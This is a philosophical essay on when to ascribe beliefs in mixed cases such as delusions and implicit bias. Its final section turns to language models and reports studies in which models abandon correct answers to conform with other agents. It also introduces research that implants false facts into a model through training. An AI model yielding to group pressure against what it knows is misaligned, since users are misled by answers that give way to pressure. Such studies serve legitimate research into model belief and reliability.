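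Schwitzgebel could also give conduct more weight than most people do. He defends a demanding standard for belief on practical grounds, because he thinks it draws our attention to what matters most about people. Surveys can't refute that recommendation, but they can show how much people would have to change the way they attribute beliefs. The change may be smaller for Daniel and Juliet than for Don, since Daniel's and Juliet's behaviour affects other people, such as a waiter or a student. The experiments didn't include a case like theirs, and Rose and colleagues name implicit racism and religious belief as subjects for later studies.

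In *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, Porcher (2018) reports the American results without disputing them, and uses them to show how natural it is to call delusions beliefs. He then argues that the dispute over whether they *are* beliefs seems to be about words. He borrows a test from the philosopher Richard Dub, who counts a dispute as merely terminological if people can't carry it on without the disputed word. Two people might agree about everything Don says, does and feels, and about what causes it, and still argue over whether he believes that Katherine is an impostor. They couldn't continue that argument without the word "believes".

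If Porcher is right, the surveys show which of these two people uses the word as most others do. That could matter to a doctor or a lawyer who has to describe Don to a family or a court, and Porcher is content for them to go on using the word. But he would rather researchers asked what causes delusions and what they are like, and the surveys can't help answer those questions because the participants knew only what Don said and did.

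## Whether belief talk loses its purpose in mixed cases

Porcher's doubt that researchers need to ask what Don believes is part of a more general charge against belief talk. Neither he nor Schwitzgebel sets out the charge in numbered steps, but we can reconstruct it like this:

1. People ascribe beliefs largely to predict and explain what others do, think and feel.
2. Ascribing a belief helps with this because people who have some of the dispositions that go with the belief usually have most of the others.
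3. In a mixed case, someone has some of these dispositions and clearly lacks others, so we have to describe them separately.
4. Once we have described them all, we can't predict or explain anything more by adding that she believes the proposition, or that she doesn't.
5. A science of the mind should use a category only if it helps to predict or explain something.
6. In mixed cases, a science of the mind should therefore stop asking what people believe.

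Schwitzgebel holds something close to the first four claims, but only Porcher draws the conclusion.

### A belief with none of the usual effects

Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, comments on a book in which the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that delusions are beliefs. He begins by imagining a woman, Daiyu, who believes that most pearls are white because she once watched the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds. Yet she says that most pearls are black, wouldn't suggest a pearl necklace to a friend looking for white jewellery, and wouldn't be surprised by a purple pearl. The belief's only effects are that she flushes on the left side of her body when she is on the telephone and says "seventeen" when asked to pick a number between one and twenty.

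Schwitzgebel expects readers to agree that Daiyu doesn't really believe this about pearls. His reason is that her state has none of the effects of a belief. The sunset doesn't rule out belief, since he thinks beliefs can have any cause, however strange. But he thinks the state must have the right effects in Daiyu herself, even if the same kind of state has them in other people. This puts him at odds with Miyazono, who treats delusions as defective beliefs.

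People could be arranged in a long line, with Daiyu at one end and an ordinary believer at the other, so that each person's dispositions differ only slightly from the next person's. Nobody could point to the place where belief begins. Schwitzgebel concludes that "believes" is a vague word, like "tall". If someone asks whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, it is often better to give his height than to answer yes or no. Schwitzgebel thinks that at least some people with delusions may be in the middle of the line, and that we should likewise describe their dispositions rather than say simply that they do or don't believe.

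The comparison with height also helps Porcher. A doctor who studies growth records heights in centimetres without having to decide who is tall. But height is a single number, whereas a description of Stefan's dispositions towards the supposed impostor could fill pages, so we would lose more convenience by dropping "believes" than by dropping "tall".

Schwitzgebel concludes that when someone departs too far from the usual pattern, the assumptions behind belief ascription start to break down. We then have to either abandon belief talk or allow that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a person believes something. He recommends allowing the indeterminacy.

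### What Porcher thinks the word leaves out

One of Porcher's three main complaints about the question of whether delusions are beliefs is that the dispute is largely verbal. Besides Dub's test, he considers a simpler one from the philosopher David Chalmers, which is to distinguish two senses of the disputed word and see whether the disagreement disappears. For example, people arguing about whether a cucumber is a fruit have nothing left to dispute once they distinguish the botanist's sense of "fruit" from the cook's. Porcher thinks the dispute over delusions is similar. Both sides agree that delusions work partly as ordinary beliefs do, but disagree about whether the resemblance is close enough to call them beliefs.

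Some of the disagreement doesn't depend on the word "belief", however. If Currie is right that many patients are only imagining things, their delusions should have little effect on expensive or dangerous decisions, whereas if Bortolotti is right, they should often affect them. Whether delusions have such effects is the kind of question that Porcher wants researchers to ask, but he underestimates how far people on both sides have been asking it already.

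His next complaint is that delusions vary too much for one label. One patient saw some empty marble tables in a café and became sure that the world would soon end. Another, JK, said that she was dead, but agreed that she could feel her heart beating. When her interviewers suggested that this was evidence that she was alive, she replied that it couldn't be, since she was dead and still had such feelings. Philosophers cite JK to show how delusions resist evidence, but her answer is also what we might expect from someone who took her own death for granted.

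The variety of delusions is a good reason to reject both general claims, that delusions are beliefs and that they aren't. It is a much weaker reason to avoid saying that a particular patient believes a particular thing. JK may have believed she was dead even if LU, who said the same, did not.

Porcher also objects that saying a patient believes her delusion explains neither what it is like for her nor what caused it. Schreber wrote that "everything that happens is in reference to me". We don't learn from hearing that he believed this how the world seemed to him, or why it came to seem that way. Folk psychology leaves out the workings of the brain, so Porcher thinks it is a poor starting point for a theory that has to connect those workings with patients' experiences. He favours Murphy's advice to find out how the mind works first, and then ask which of its products and breakdowns matter to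 us. Murphy thinks explanations should draw on patients' experiences and social lives as well as on molecules.

But the same complaint applies to Mina. Saying she believes that class starts at 2 pm explains why she is crossing the campus, but not how her brain stores the information or what it is like to be in a hurry. If this made the ascription useless to science, it would be useless in ordinary cases as well as mixed ones. Porcher comes close to accepting this, since he doubts that folk psychology can explain other complicated phenomena either.

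His own example of Wang, who became kinder because she thought she was in an afterlife, shows what we would lose without belief talk. A neuroscientist might discover why she became convinced that she had died. To understand why the conviction made her cheerful and considerate rather than desperate, we also need to know what else she took to be true.

### Indeterminate talk and practical talk

Schwitzgebel and Porcher agree that there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Stefan, who says his wife is missing but never looks for her, believes what he says. They disagree about whether philosophers should keep using the word "believes" in such cases. Schwitzgebel would keep it, in philosophy as well as in everyday life. He borrows Ramsey's description of beliefs as the maps by which we steer, and says that in many cases of delusion there is no single consistent map. Porcher accepts indeterminate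 belief talk when precision isn't important, but can't see how it would help build a theory of delusion. He would leave the word to practical settings such as therapy and forensic work, where people can't avoid it.

Precision may matter more in those settings than anywhere else. If a man has attacked his neighbour, a court may need to know whether he believed the neighbour was about to kill him. If "believes" is too vague for researchers, it seems too vague for judges as well.

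Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, worries that a graded notion of belief would be impractical. People often assume that whether a patient really believes what she says bears on whether she is responsible for her actions, how doctors should treat her and whether anyone may suspend her rights. Bortolotti thinks an all-or-nothing notion would make debates about these questions more straightforward, at least on paper, though she allows that responsibility might come in degrees too.

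Schwitzgebel answers that these decisions *are* complicated, and that philosophers would mislead people by making them look simple. He seems right. A court's need to reach a verdict doesn't show that there was always a definite fact about what the attacker believed. The court could ask narrower questions, such as whether he felt in danger when he struck and whether he had tried to get away.

### What a nurse learns from the word "believes"

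Whether belief talk helps us predict what someone will do depends on how much we already know about her and how strongly her dispositions are correlated. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Some patients in a hospital think the nurses are poisoning the food. Each patient may or may not be disposed to say so, feel afraid at mealtimes, conclude that the other patients are in danger, and refuse the food. A psychiatrist knows what every patient says, feels and concludes, but hasn't seen them eat. She says a patient "believes" the food is poisoned if the patient has at least two of these three dispositions, and "doesn't believe" it otherwise. A new nurse wants to predict whether a patient called Ruth will refuse her lunch.

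The hospital has two wards. The dispositions are strongly correlated on Ash ward, where half of the patients have a 0.9 chance of having each disposition and the other half have a 0.1 chance. They are only weakly correlated on Birch ward, where the chances are 0.6 and 0.4. Within each half of a ward, having one disposition doesn't make a patient any more or less likely to have another.

Before the nurse knows anything about Ruth, the chance that she will refuse lunch is 0.5 on either ward. Suppose he then hears her say that the food is poisoned. If she is on Ash ward, there is now a 0.9 chance that she is in the half with the stronger tendencies, so the chance that she will refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she is on Birch ward, the chance that she will refuse is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The table shows what happens when he also hears from the psychiatrist.

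| What the nurse knows | Chance of refusing lunch on Ash ward | Chance of refusing lunch on Birch ward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Ruth | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ruth says the food is poisoned | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| She says so, and the psychiatrist says she believes it | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| She says so, but the psychiatrist says she doesn't believe it | 0.18 | 0.48 |

On Ash ward, the nurse learns a great deal from the psychiatrist's answer. If she says that Ruth doesn't believe it, he should expect Ruth to eat, despite what Ruth says. On Birch ward, he learns nothing useful from her answer.

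The charge is correct that if the nurse already knows all four of Ruth's dispositions, the psychiatrist's opinion changes no prediction on either ward, because she bases it on facts he already has. But the same would be true of a patient who had all four dispositions, and of Mina. A complete description makes any summary of it redundant, so this redundancy isn't special to mixed cases.

In a mixed case, the evidence supports both answers. Suppose the nurse knows that Ruth says the food is poisoned but eats it anyway. On Ash ward, patients in either half are equally likely to combine these dispositions, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. For the nurse, the chance that Ruth is afraid at mealtimes is therefore 0.5, as if he knew nothing about her. If the psychiatrist then says that Ruth believes the food is poisoned, the chance rises to about 0.85. A belief ascription by someone who knows more can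 thus be informative even in a mixed case, though the nurse would have done better to ask the psychiatrist whether Ruth was afraid.

The example also bears on explanation. On Ash ward, something about the two halves makes the patients' dispositions go together, and researchers would want to know what it is. It might be a stored representation, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would expect, or something different. Researchers would find roughly the people they need to compare by asking which patients believe the food is poisoned. On Birch ward, they would have much less to find.

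Real wards could resemble either of these, and the answer may vary from one delusion to another. Studies of how often patients act on their delusions can't show which by themselves, because we also need to know how closely each patient's words, feelings, conclusions and actions go together.

### Moving house to escape the neighbours

People with delusions of persecution sometimes move house several times to escape spies, or change city and job to avoid hostile aliens. Some cut off their families to protect them from the government agents they think are following them. Bortolotti thinks they do these things because they believe they are in danger. Someone who only imagines that aliens are chasing her may feel frightened and flinch, as people do at films, but these reactions won't last much longer than the pretence.

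Her argument is the most direct reply to the charge. If we only listed a woman's dispositions to move house, change jobs and ignore her sister's calls, we would not know how those actions were connected. When we say she believes that spies are after her, we state her reason for all three. By Davidson's standard, we also explain her actions if the belief helped to cause them.

We should be careful about generalising from diagnosed patients. According to *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, a survey of the debate, one diagnostic criterion for delusions is that they lead to action. If so, people who never act on their strange convictions are less likely to be diagnosed, and words and conduct may seem to match more closely in the clinic than they do elsewhere.

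But the woman who flees from spies isn't a mixed case. Bortolotti also discusses a patient who says the nurses are poisoning her but eats the food they give her. She suggests that such patients may fail to act because of depression, conflicting attitudes or something in their surroundings. Excuses of this kind might or might not apply to Stefan. She calls her view "modest" because she claims only that it does at least as well as its rivals, not that it explains everything about delusions. She also sets a low bar for belief. A belief must have meaningful connections with a person's other mental states, and it must be something that *can* lead to action in *some* relevant circumstances. On this view, the patient believes the nurses are poisoning her, and a dog that chases a squirrel up an oak tree has beliefs too.

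When belief requires so little, we can ascribe it to more patients but infer less from each ascription. If we know only that a patient believes, in this sense, that her lunch is poisoned, we don't know whether she will eat it. Bortolotti therefore shows that belief talk can explain much of what patients do, but not that it explains much about patients whose words and acts conflict.

Bortolotti also argues that these states are beliefs because ordinary beliefs often have the same faults. People hold on to prejudices and superstitions against the evidence, and fail to act on what they say. She thinks that if irrationality disqualifies delusions as beliefs, it also disqualifies many of these. Tumulty is tempted to accept that result and deny that either group are beliefs in the full sense. Both positions are consistent, so we can't choose between them from the comparison alone. But it does suggest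 that delusions pose no special problem for belief talk.

Treating patients as believers may also help them. Bortolotti quotes a patient, R. Chapman, who worked out four steps for dealing with paranoid thoughts: question, recognise, counterargue and replace them. Some inconclusive evidence suggests that therapy in which patients consider other explanations for their experiences can weaken their delusions when they also take effective medication. We would expect a belief to respond to reasons in this way, at least a little. Porcher can welcome this, since he allows belief talk in settings such as therapy. But a therapist who expects a patient's conviction to weaken when the patient finds a better explanation is also making a prediction that researchers can test.

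Bortolotti concedes that a mature science might replace our notion of belief with several others. She compares beliefs to Cinderella, who never existed, although some real girls have had similar lives. But she asks what we should say about delusions until the new vocabulary arrives, and how scientists could develop it except by gradually revising the concepts they have. Porcher would answer that they can study the causes directly. They will still have to decide which patients to study, and at present they do this partly by asking people what they believe.

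### A word for how people live

Schwitzgebel has a different reason for keeping the word "belief". In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that when the facts allow us to classify something in more than one way, we may choose the way that best serves our purposes. The facts settle that a coffee mug is not a person, but they don't settle whether a fetus is one, or whether an imaginary conscious robot would be, and people's answers express their values. He thinks the facts also leave open whether Daniel, who preaches respect for the working poor but condescends to waiters, believes what he preaches.

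Schwitzgebel first argues that because "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, philosophers should use it for the most important thing it could plausibly mean, unless there is a good reason not to. He thinks people's general ways of acting and reacting matter more than what they sincerely endorse when they stop to think. He suggests the word "judgment" for what people endorse. In these terms, Daniel judges that the working poor deserve equal respect, but doesn't fully believe it.

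He gives three further reasons for using the word this way. Doing so expresses the value we place on how people live, keeps philosophers interested in the whole of life and not just its intellectual side, and makes it harder for people to flatter themselves. If sincere endorsement were enough for belief, Daniel could find out what he believes about the working poor just by asking himself, and the answer would flatter him. On Schwitzgebel's view, Daniel would also have to look at how he treats them and what he assumes about them.

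Critics worry that Daniel might resent hearing that he doesn't fully believe what he says, and that a gentler approach would do more to change him. Schwitzgebel replies that psychologists haven't established whether gentle or frank criticism works better. Another worry is that Daniel might feel less need to change, since his rudeness would no longer conflict with what he believes. Schwitzgebel doubts that many people would reason this way. He has no objection in principle to philosophers who, like Gendler, use "belief" for what people endorse and draw attention to people's conduct in other ways. He only guesses that his own approach would work faster.

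This gives belief talk a purpose that the charge overlooks. When Daniel's grandmother asks whether he really believes in equal respect, she wants him to notice how he treated the last waiter. She isn't trying to predict how he will treat the next one, because she already can. Her question is useful because his case is mixed, and she would have no reason to ask it if he lived up to his words.

But Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't show that a science of the mind needs the concept of belief. Porcher could accept the whole argument and still tell researchers to study something else. The argument is also stronger for Daniel than for Stefan. Daniel may be able to treat waiters better once he sees the problem, but it is much less clear what Stefan would gain from learning that he only partly believes his wife is missing.

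### Measures that disagree

Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, argues for removing belief from cognitive science altogether, not only in mixed cases. The argument starts from the idea that if something is real, different ways of detecting it should give similar results. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen ways of calculating the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. They relied on quite different phenomena, such as radioactive decay and the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, but gave practically the same number. This helped to convince sceptical scientists that molecules exist.

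Jenson calls something "fragile" if different ways of detecting it give very different results that nobody can explain away. He thinks sufficiently fragile things don't exist. General personality traits may be an example, since a child who is more assertive than another at breakfast is often not the more assertive one in the playroom. He argues belief is fragile too, because what people say often conflicts with what they do.

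In one of Jenson's examples, psychologists asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the far right, and explained their choice by its colour or texture. Jenson infers that they believed the stockings differed if we go by their words, but not if we go by their behaviour. Yet someone who picks the right-hand pair may well think it is better. The experiment seems to show that people can be wrong about *why* they chose something, and they can be wrong about that while sincerely believing that the stockings differed.

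In another experiment, people refused to wear a sweater that had supposedly belonged to Adolf Hitler, even after the experimenters told them it had been thoroughly washed. Jenson takes this to suggest that they believed evil could contaminate them through the wool, and he expects that at least some of them would deny believing this if asked. But they might simply have found the sweater disgusting, much as Hanna is frightened on a walkway she thinks is safe.

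Jenson's main evidence comes from the implicit association test, in which people sort words and faces as quickly as they can. Many take longer when "good" shares a button with black faces than when it shares one with white faces. He quotes a review that compared these results with the preferences people reported. The average preference for white people, divided by how much people varied, was 0.80 on the sorting tests and 0.31 in the self-reports.

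This is a large difference, but Jenson exaggerates when he calls it the widest possible disagreement. Both figures show an average preference for white people, and averages don't show how many individuals had test results that differed from what they said. The test is also at best indirect evidence of what people believe, because it measures how quickly they associate faces with good and bad words. Jenson replies that people with racist attitudes usually have them because of racist beliefs. He may often be right, but he would need independent evidence for this before treating the test as a measure of belief.

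Jenson has also chosen cases in which words and conduct seem to conflict. To find out whether belief is fragile in general, we would have to include all the times when people say the shop is open and then walk to it. In terms of the invented hospital, he thinks people's dispositions are as loosely connected as those of the patients on Birch ward. His examples show that some patients are like Ruth, but they don't show which ward is typical.

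Jenson's criticism of in-between belief is stronger. He imagines Sarah, a social scientist and civil rights activist who also handles admissions at her university. A routine check shows that she has been turning down a disproportionate number of applicants with names such as DeShawn and LaTonya. Jenson thinks we learn little about why she does this or how she could stop if we say that she is in between believing and not believing in racial equality.

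Jenson suggests that Sarah may have two different kinds of mental state. An "automatic representation" of black people as less intelligent affects her quick reactions, while a "control representation" of them as equal guides what she says and writes. Automatic processes tend to take over when people are tired, so her decisions should be more biased late in the day. A dispositionalist could add this to a description of Sarah after observing it, but Jenson's proposal gives us a reason to look for it beforehand. He admits that the proposal is only a sketch and may be wrong.

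Even if Jenson's proposal is right, it may not remove as much as he claims. Both of Sarah's representations are about how intelligent black people are, and both affect what she does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably call them beliefs. Jenson refuses, because he thinks nothing of scientific interest is true of both kinds that isn't already true of each separately. He compares "belief" to "tree". No biological group contains all trees and nothing else, since some trees are more closely related to plants that aren't trees than to other trees. Botanists who classify plants therefore don't need the category, though everyone else can go on using it. But ecologists who study forests count trees all the time. A category that is useless to one science may be useful to another, and this could be true of belief.

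### Beliefs as simplified models

Juliet's bias may not come from what she believes. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, complain that philosophers treat nearly every conflict between words and conduct as a puzzle about belief. Suppose Juliet invites only white students to special meetings after class because she finds them more appealing. This is unjust, but she needn't think that black students are less intelligent. Similarly, a man who is biased against women when helping to choose a new colleague may be fully convinced that they are as able as men, but feel more comfortable with other men.

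If this is right, some apparently mixed cases are not mixed cases of *belief*. We could say without qualification that the man believes women are equally able, and this would correctly predict what he says in an argument and what he concludes from a woman's test results. To predict how he votes on the appointment, we would also need to know whose company he likes. Belief talk would still serve its purpose in his case, and our mistake would have been to expect it to do what talk about preferences does.

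Crane and Farkas agree with Schwitzgebel that our unconscious mental life consists of dispositions, but deny that it divides neatly into separate beliefs and desires. On their view, when we say that someone believes something, we are using a simplified model of a much less definite whole. Such a model can be useful even if nothing in the mind matches it piece by piece. Even "Mina believes that class starts at 2 pm" is a simplification, but it leaves out little that matters for predicting where she will be, whereas "Juliet believes in equality" may leave out a great deal.

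One way to resist both Porcher and Jenson is to treat belief ascriptions as simplified models. Scientists often use such models and change them when they stop working, so a science of the mind could use belief ascriptions for some purposes without assuming they describe how the mind is built. It would still need a way to tell when a model of someone as a believer has stopped working and a different one would do better.

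We could start with how Juliet marks essays. If she merely prefers the company of white students, she should mark a black student's essay fairly when she reads it at home and will never meet the student. If she still gives it a lower mark when she knows the student is black, that preference won't explain why, and we would have to ask again what she believes about black students' intelligence.

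## Ascribing beliefs to language models

Researchers can make a language model mark the same essay a hundred times, with no memory of having seen it, while changing only the name at the top. They can also copy a conversation partway through and ask a question in the copy without affecting the original. Neither is possible with Juliet, so we can learn far more about how a model responds in different conditions than about how she would. We still have to decide whether a pattern in the model's responses is a belief and, if so, what exactly has it.

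### Where a model's answers come from

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Software builds a reply by picking one of the more likely ones, adding it to the text and running the calculation again. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these by training the model to predict a huge amount of human writing, then adjust them so that it answers questions helpfully. To let a model act, they connect it to tools. If it outputs a request to search the web, run a program or send an email, other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. Each reply therefore depends on the weights and on all the text so far, which often begins with instructions that the user can't see. These may include claims the model should make or a character it should play.

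Suppose Amira asks the assistant on a baking website how hot her oven should be for a cake, and it answers 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. The website's owner may have put that figure in the hidden instructions, or told the model to play an eccentric Victorian cook. Other people in the same chat may all have recommended 450°F just before Amira asked. Or the model's developers may have trained it on thousands of documents that give this temperature. Amira sees the same answer in every case, but how the assistant responds if she objects, or if she asks again in a new chat, may depend on which of these caused it.

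The surveys about Don showed that most people take a person to believe what she sincerely and repeatedly asserts. A model's assertion is weaker evidence of belief, because anyone who controls its instructions can change what it asserts. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive. It argues that having a belief need not involve anything as demanding as consciousness, so the everyday habit of ascribing beliefs to models gives us some reason to accept those ascriptions, though further evidence could defeat it.

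### What would have the belief

If the assistant's answer comes from its training, it will probably give the same answer to everyone, and we might say that the model itself believes cakes bake at 450°F. If it is playing the Victorian cook, the belief seems to belong to the cook. If it is following the other people in the chat, we would expect it to give that answer only in that conversation.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may run two replies in the same conversation on different machines. Chalmers says that these virtual entities have "quasi-beliefs", a term that lets us discuss how they behave without settling whether they really believe anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra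 Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account is mostly about the mechanics of conversation and leaves out experience. Anyone who thinks belief requires experience will also need to know whether the virtual entity has experiences.

Other researchers start from the character a model plays. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Shanahan and colleagues to understand a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. In a later version of the proposal, a model is always selecting a character that suits the context, because its original training taught it to continue a text as the writer would.

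An actor playing Ptolemy does not share Ptolemy's belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and we can ask the actor about it after the show. This is harder with a model, because if we tell it to stop playing a Victorian cook, it will go back to being a helpful assistant, which on this view is another character.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much a belief belongs to the model and how much to a particular run of it. In one test, they gave a model the record of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is the werewolf. The model wrote five separate passages of reasoning about one player. The researchers then continued each passage several times, asking for the probability that this player was the werewolf. They did the same with medical cases and with predictions about social science experiments, using two models,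 Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about a single case depended on which passage of reasoning it was continuing. Answers given after one passage helped to predict the model's decision after another passage about the same case, but answers given after the same passage usually predicted it better. So the model had a general leaning about each player, and the reasoning in a particular run could lead it to a more specific view.

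This suggests that we can choose what to ascribe a belief to according to what we want to predict. If we say that the model believes Paris is the capital of France, we know what to expect in nearly any conversation. But we might be wrong about half the runs if we say that the model believes player three is the werewolf, so we would do better to ascribe that belief to one run.

A model may not have a settled belief even within a single conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to pick a target and stick to it throughout a dialogue. After each turn, the researchers copy the dialogue and ask in the copy which target the model picked. If the answers change from turn to turn, it would be misleading to say that the model believed all along that it had picked a particular target, even if everything it said in the main dialogue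 was consistent.

### What each account requires of a model

Some versions of dispositionalism are easy for a model to satisfy. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. An assistant that controlled Amira's oven and aimed to make good cakes would have the belief about 450°F if it was disposed to set the dial there. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, programs that use a language model to decide what to do, can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers.

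Schwitzgebel asks for more, because his stereotypes include conscious experiences. A belief* doesn't require them, and he suggests what it would take for a model to have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France:

1. It consistently gives this answer when someone asks.
2. It often outputs the same thing when this is relevant to another question.
3. It rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that obviously follows from it.
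4. It draws straightforward conclusions from it together with its other beliefs*, when these matter to what it is about to output.
5. These tendencies stay fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions for belief* vague, as he does for belief in people. In March 2025 he asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as number 26 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought it had no belief* about this, though models of the time probably did have one about Paris.

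Interpretationists can apply their account without deciding whether a model is conscious. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Much depends on how accurate those predictions must be. The principle of charity might also lead us to reinterpret Amira's assistant. If it gives everyone else the right temperature, we could suppose that it "knows" the right temperature and has been following instructions, just as we would suppose that an actor knows the Earth goes round the Sun even when the script says otherwise.

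Representationalists look at a system's internal workings. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They survey several philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. A representationalist also cannot dismiss a model as a version of Block's machine, because a model calculates its replies rather than looking them up in a list.

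But a model can represent something without believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose roughly four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy (such states are mostly right about the world), coherence (they fit together), uniformity (they work the same way for different subjects) and use (they affect what the model does). The last condition resembles Davidson's requirement that a belief must help cause an act to explain it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that to understand a system we need to know its attitudes as well as the propositions they are about. If researchers found "cakes bake at 450°F" represented in a model, the model might believe this, or might only be supposing it for a story.

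### Which dispositions a model can have

A model can have dispositions to answer questions in certain ways and to write out conclusions that follow from earlier statements. If it has tools, it can also have dispositions to act. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that helps a nurse and has left a patient's pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty, and asks whether anyone has moved them. We would naturally say that it thought the pills were still there. If belief requires bodily action, a robot like this could have beliefs but a program that only exchanges text could not.

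A model can also have dispositions that its behaviour doesn't show. Suppose a hospital instructs its chatbot never to discuss doses. The chatbot's silence about a dose is like Joe's silence when a bomb will go off if he speaks. We can check whether the instruction explains the silence by removing it and asking again. Instructions to *assert* something are harder to classify, because they may give the model either a reason to pretend or new evidence. A recipe can give a person new evidence in this way, since someone who reads in it that an oven must be at 450°F often comes to believe it.

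Dispositions to have experiences are the most disputed. Joe, for example, would feel surprised if his beer were gone. A model can output "How surprising!", but people disagree about whether it could feel anything. Schwitzgebel expects this disagreement to last because the tests researchers might use depend on theories of consciousness that others reasonably reject.

To infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour, we also need to know what it wants, just as the neighbour needed to know what Nadia and Tom wanted. Experimenters can give a model a goal, but it may not act on it. If it turns down a bet, it may think the event is unlikely, or it may be ignoring the stakes they gave it.

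### Six agents with the same wrong answer

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) adapted Asch's experiment for language models. They tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions about reasoning and language. Each model answered the questions first alone, and then after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. They measured conformity by counting the questions that a model got right alone but wrong after the other agents had answered.

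They also ran versions with several rounds of discussion. In the "trust" version, the other agents were right in the early rounds and wrong in the last. In the "doubt" version, the other agents were wrong at first and then right. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong for the largest model in each of five families.

| Model | Others give a wrong answer once | Others right at first, then wrong | Others wrong at first, then right |
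|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

Weng and colleagues call all of these "conformity rates", but the last column shows how often a model answered wrongly just after six other agents had answered correctly. Llama3-70B did so 69.9 per cent of the time, on questions it could answer correctly by itself. If we had ascribed the right answer to it as a belief because it gave that answer when asked alone, we would have expected it to agree with the others. Someone who knew only that the others had been wrong in every earlier round would have made a better prediction.

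We could instead ascribe to the model the belief that the other agents are usually wrong. This would explain why it avoided their answer. We would then also expect new behaviour, such as rejecting their advice on an unrelated subject or warning another user about them. If the model did neither, saying that it "believes the group is unreliable" would only redescribe the earlier rounds.

Like Asch, Weng and colleagues asked for explanations. In 514 cases of conformity, they asked the models why they had chosen their answers, what they thought of the others' answers, and what they would choose now. Llama3-70B admitted in 160 of 254 cases that the others had influenced it, and in most of these it changed its answer. Qwen2-72B admitted it in only 7 of 260 cases and usually kept its answer.

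A question such as "Why did you choose that?" may itself suggest to a model that it has made a mistake, so Llama3-70B may have been giving way to the questioner just as it had given way to the group. This makes it uncertain whether the first model was a complier and the second an unaware yielder. An example where Llama3-70B worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong one is better evidence. Copying the conversation would also help here, because a researcher can ask the copy to mark another student's answer to the same question without affecting the original session. Asch could not ask a subject privately what a ruler would show without affecting the rest of the session.

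These models are now old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the missing word in ten sentences, a hundred times per sentence. In a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". Each model then had to choose between two possible words, with two others as fillers, first on its own and then after up to ten other "participants" had all picked the word it chose less often.

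When ten participants picked another word that the model had often written by itself, the model became, on average, 49 percentage points more likely to choose that word. If they picked a word that the model had never written, the increase was 30 points when the word largely kept the sentence's meaning and 24 points when it changed the meaning somewhat. There was no increase when the word changed the meaning a great deal. Asch's subjects also yielded less when the group was more obviously wrong, though many still yielded.

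When ten participants picked another of the model's own frequent words, the increase was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 but 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five participants had about the same effect as ten.

If we say that GPT-6 Luna believes "relentless" is the best word, we will wrongly expect it to resist a group that prefers a synonym. We predict better if we say it believes the gap needs a word with roughly that meaning, because it does resist an unrelated word. A well-chosen belief ascription can therefore predict some of these results, but not all of them, because the models moved almost as readily towards words that changed the meaning somewhat as towards words that kept it. To predict how far a model will move, we also need to know which model it is, how many participants there are and which word they picked.

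### Facts that developers implant

In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set out to make a model believe something false. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims. Some were quite plausible claims about recent events. Others were obviously false, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than its square. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F.

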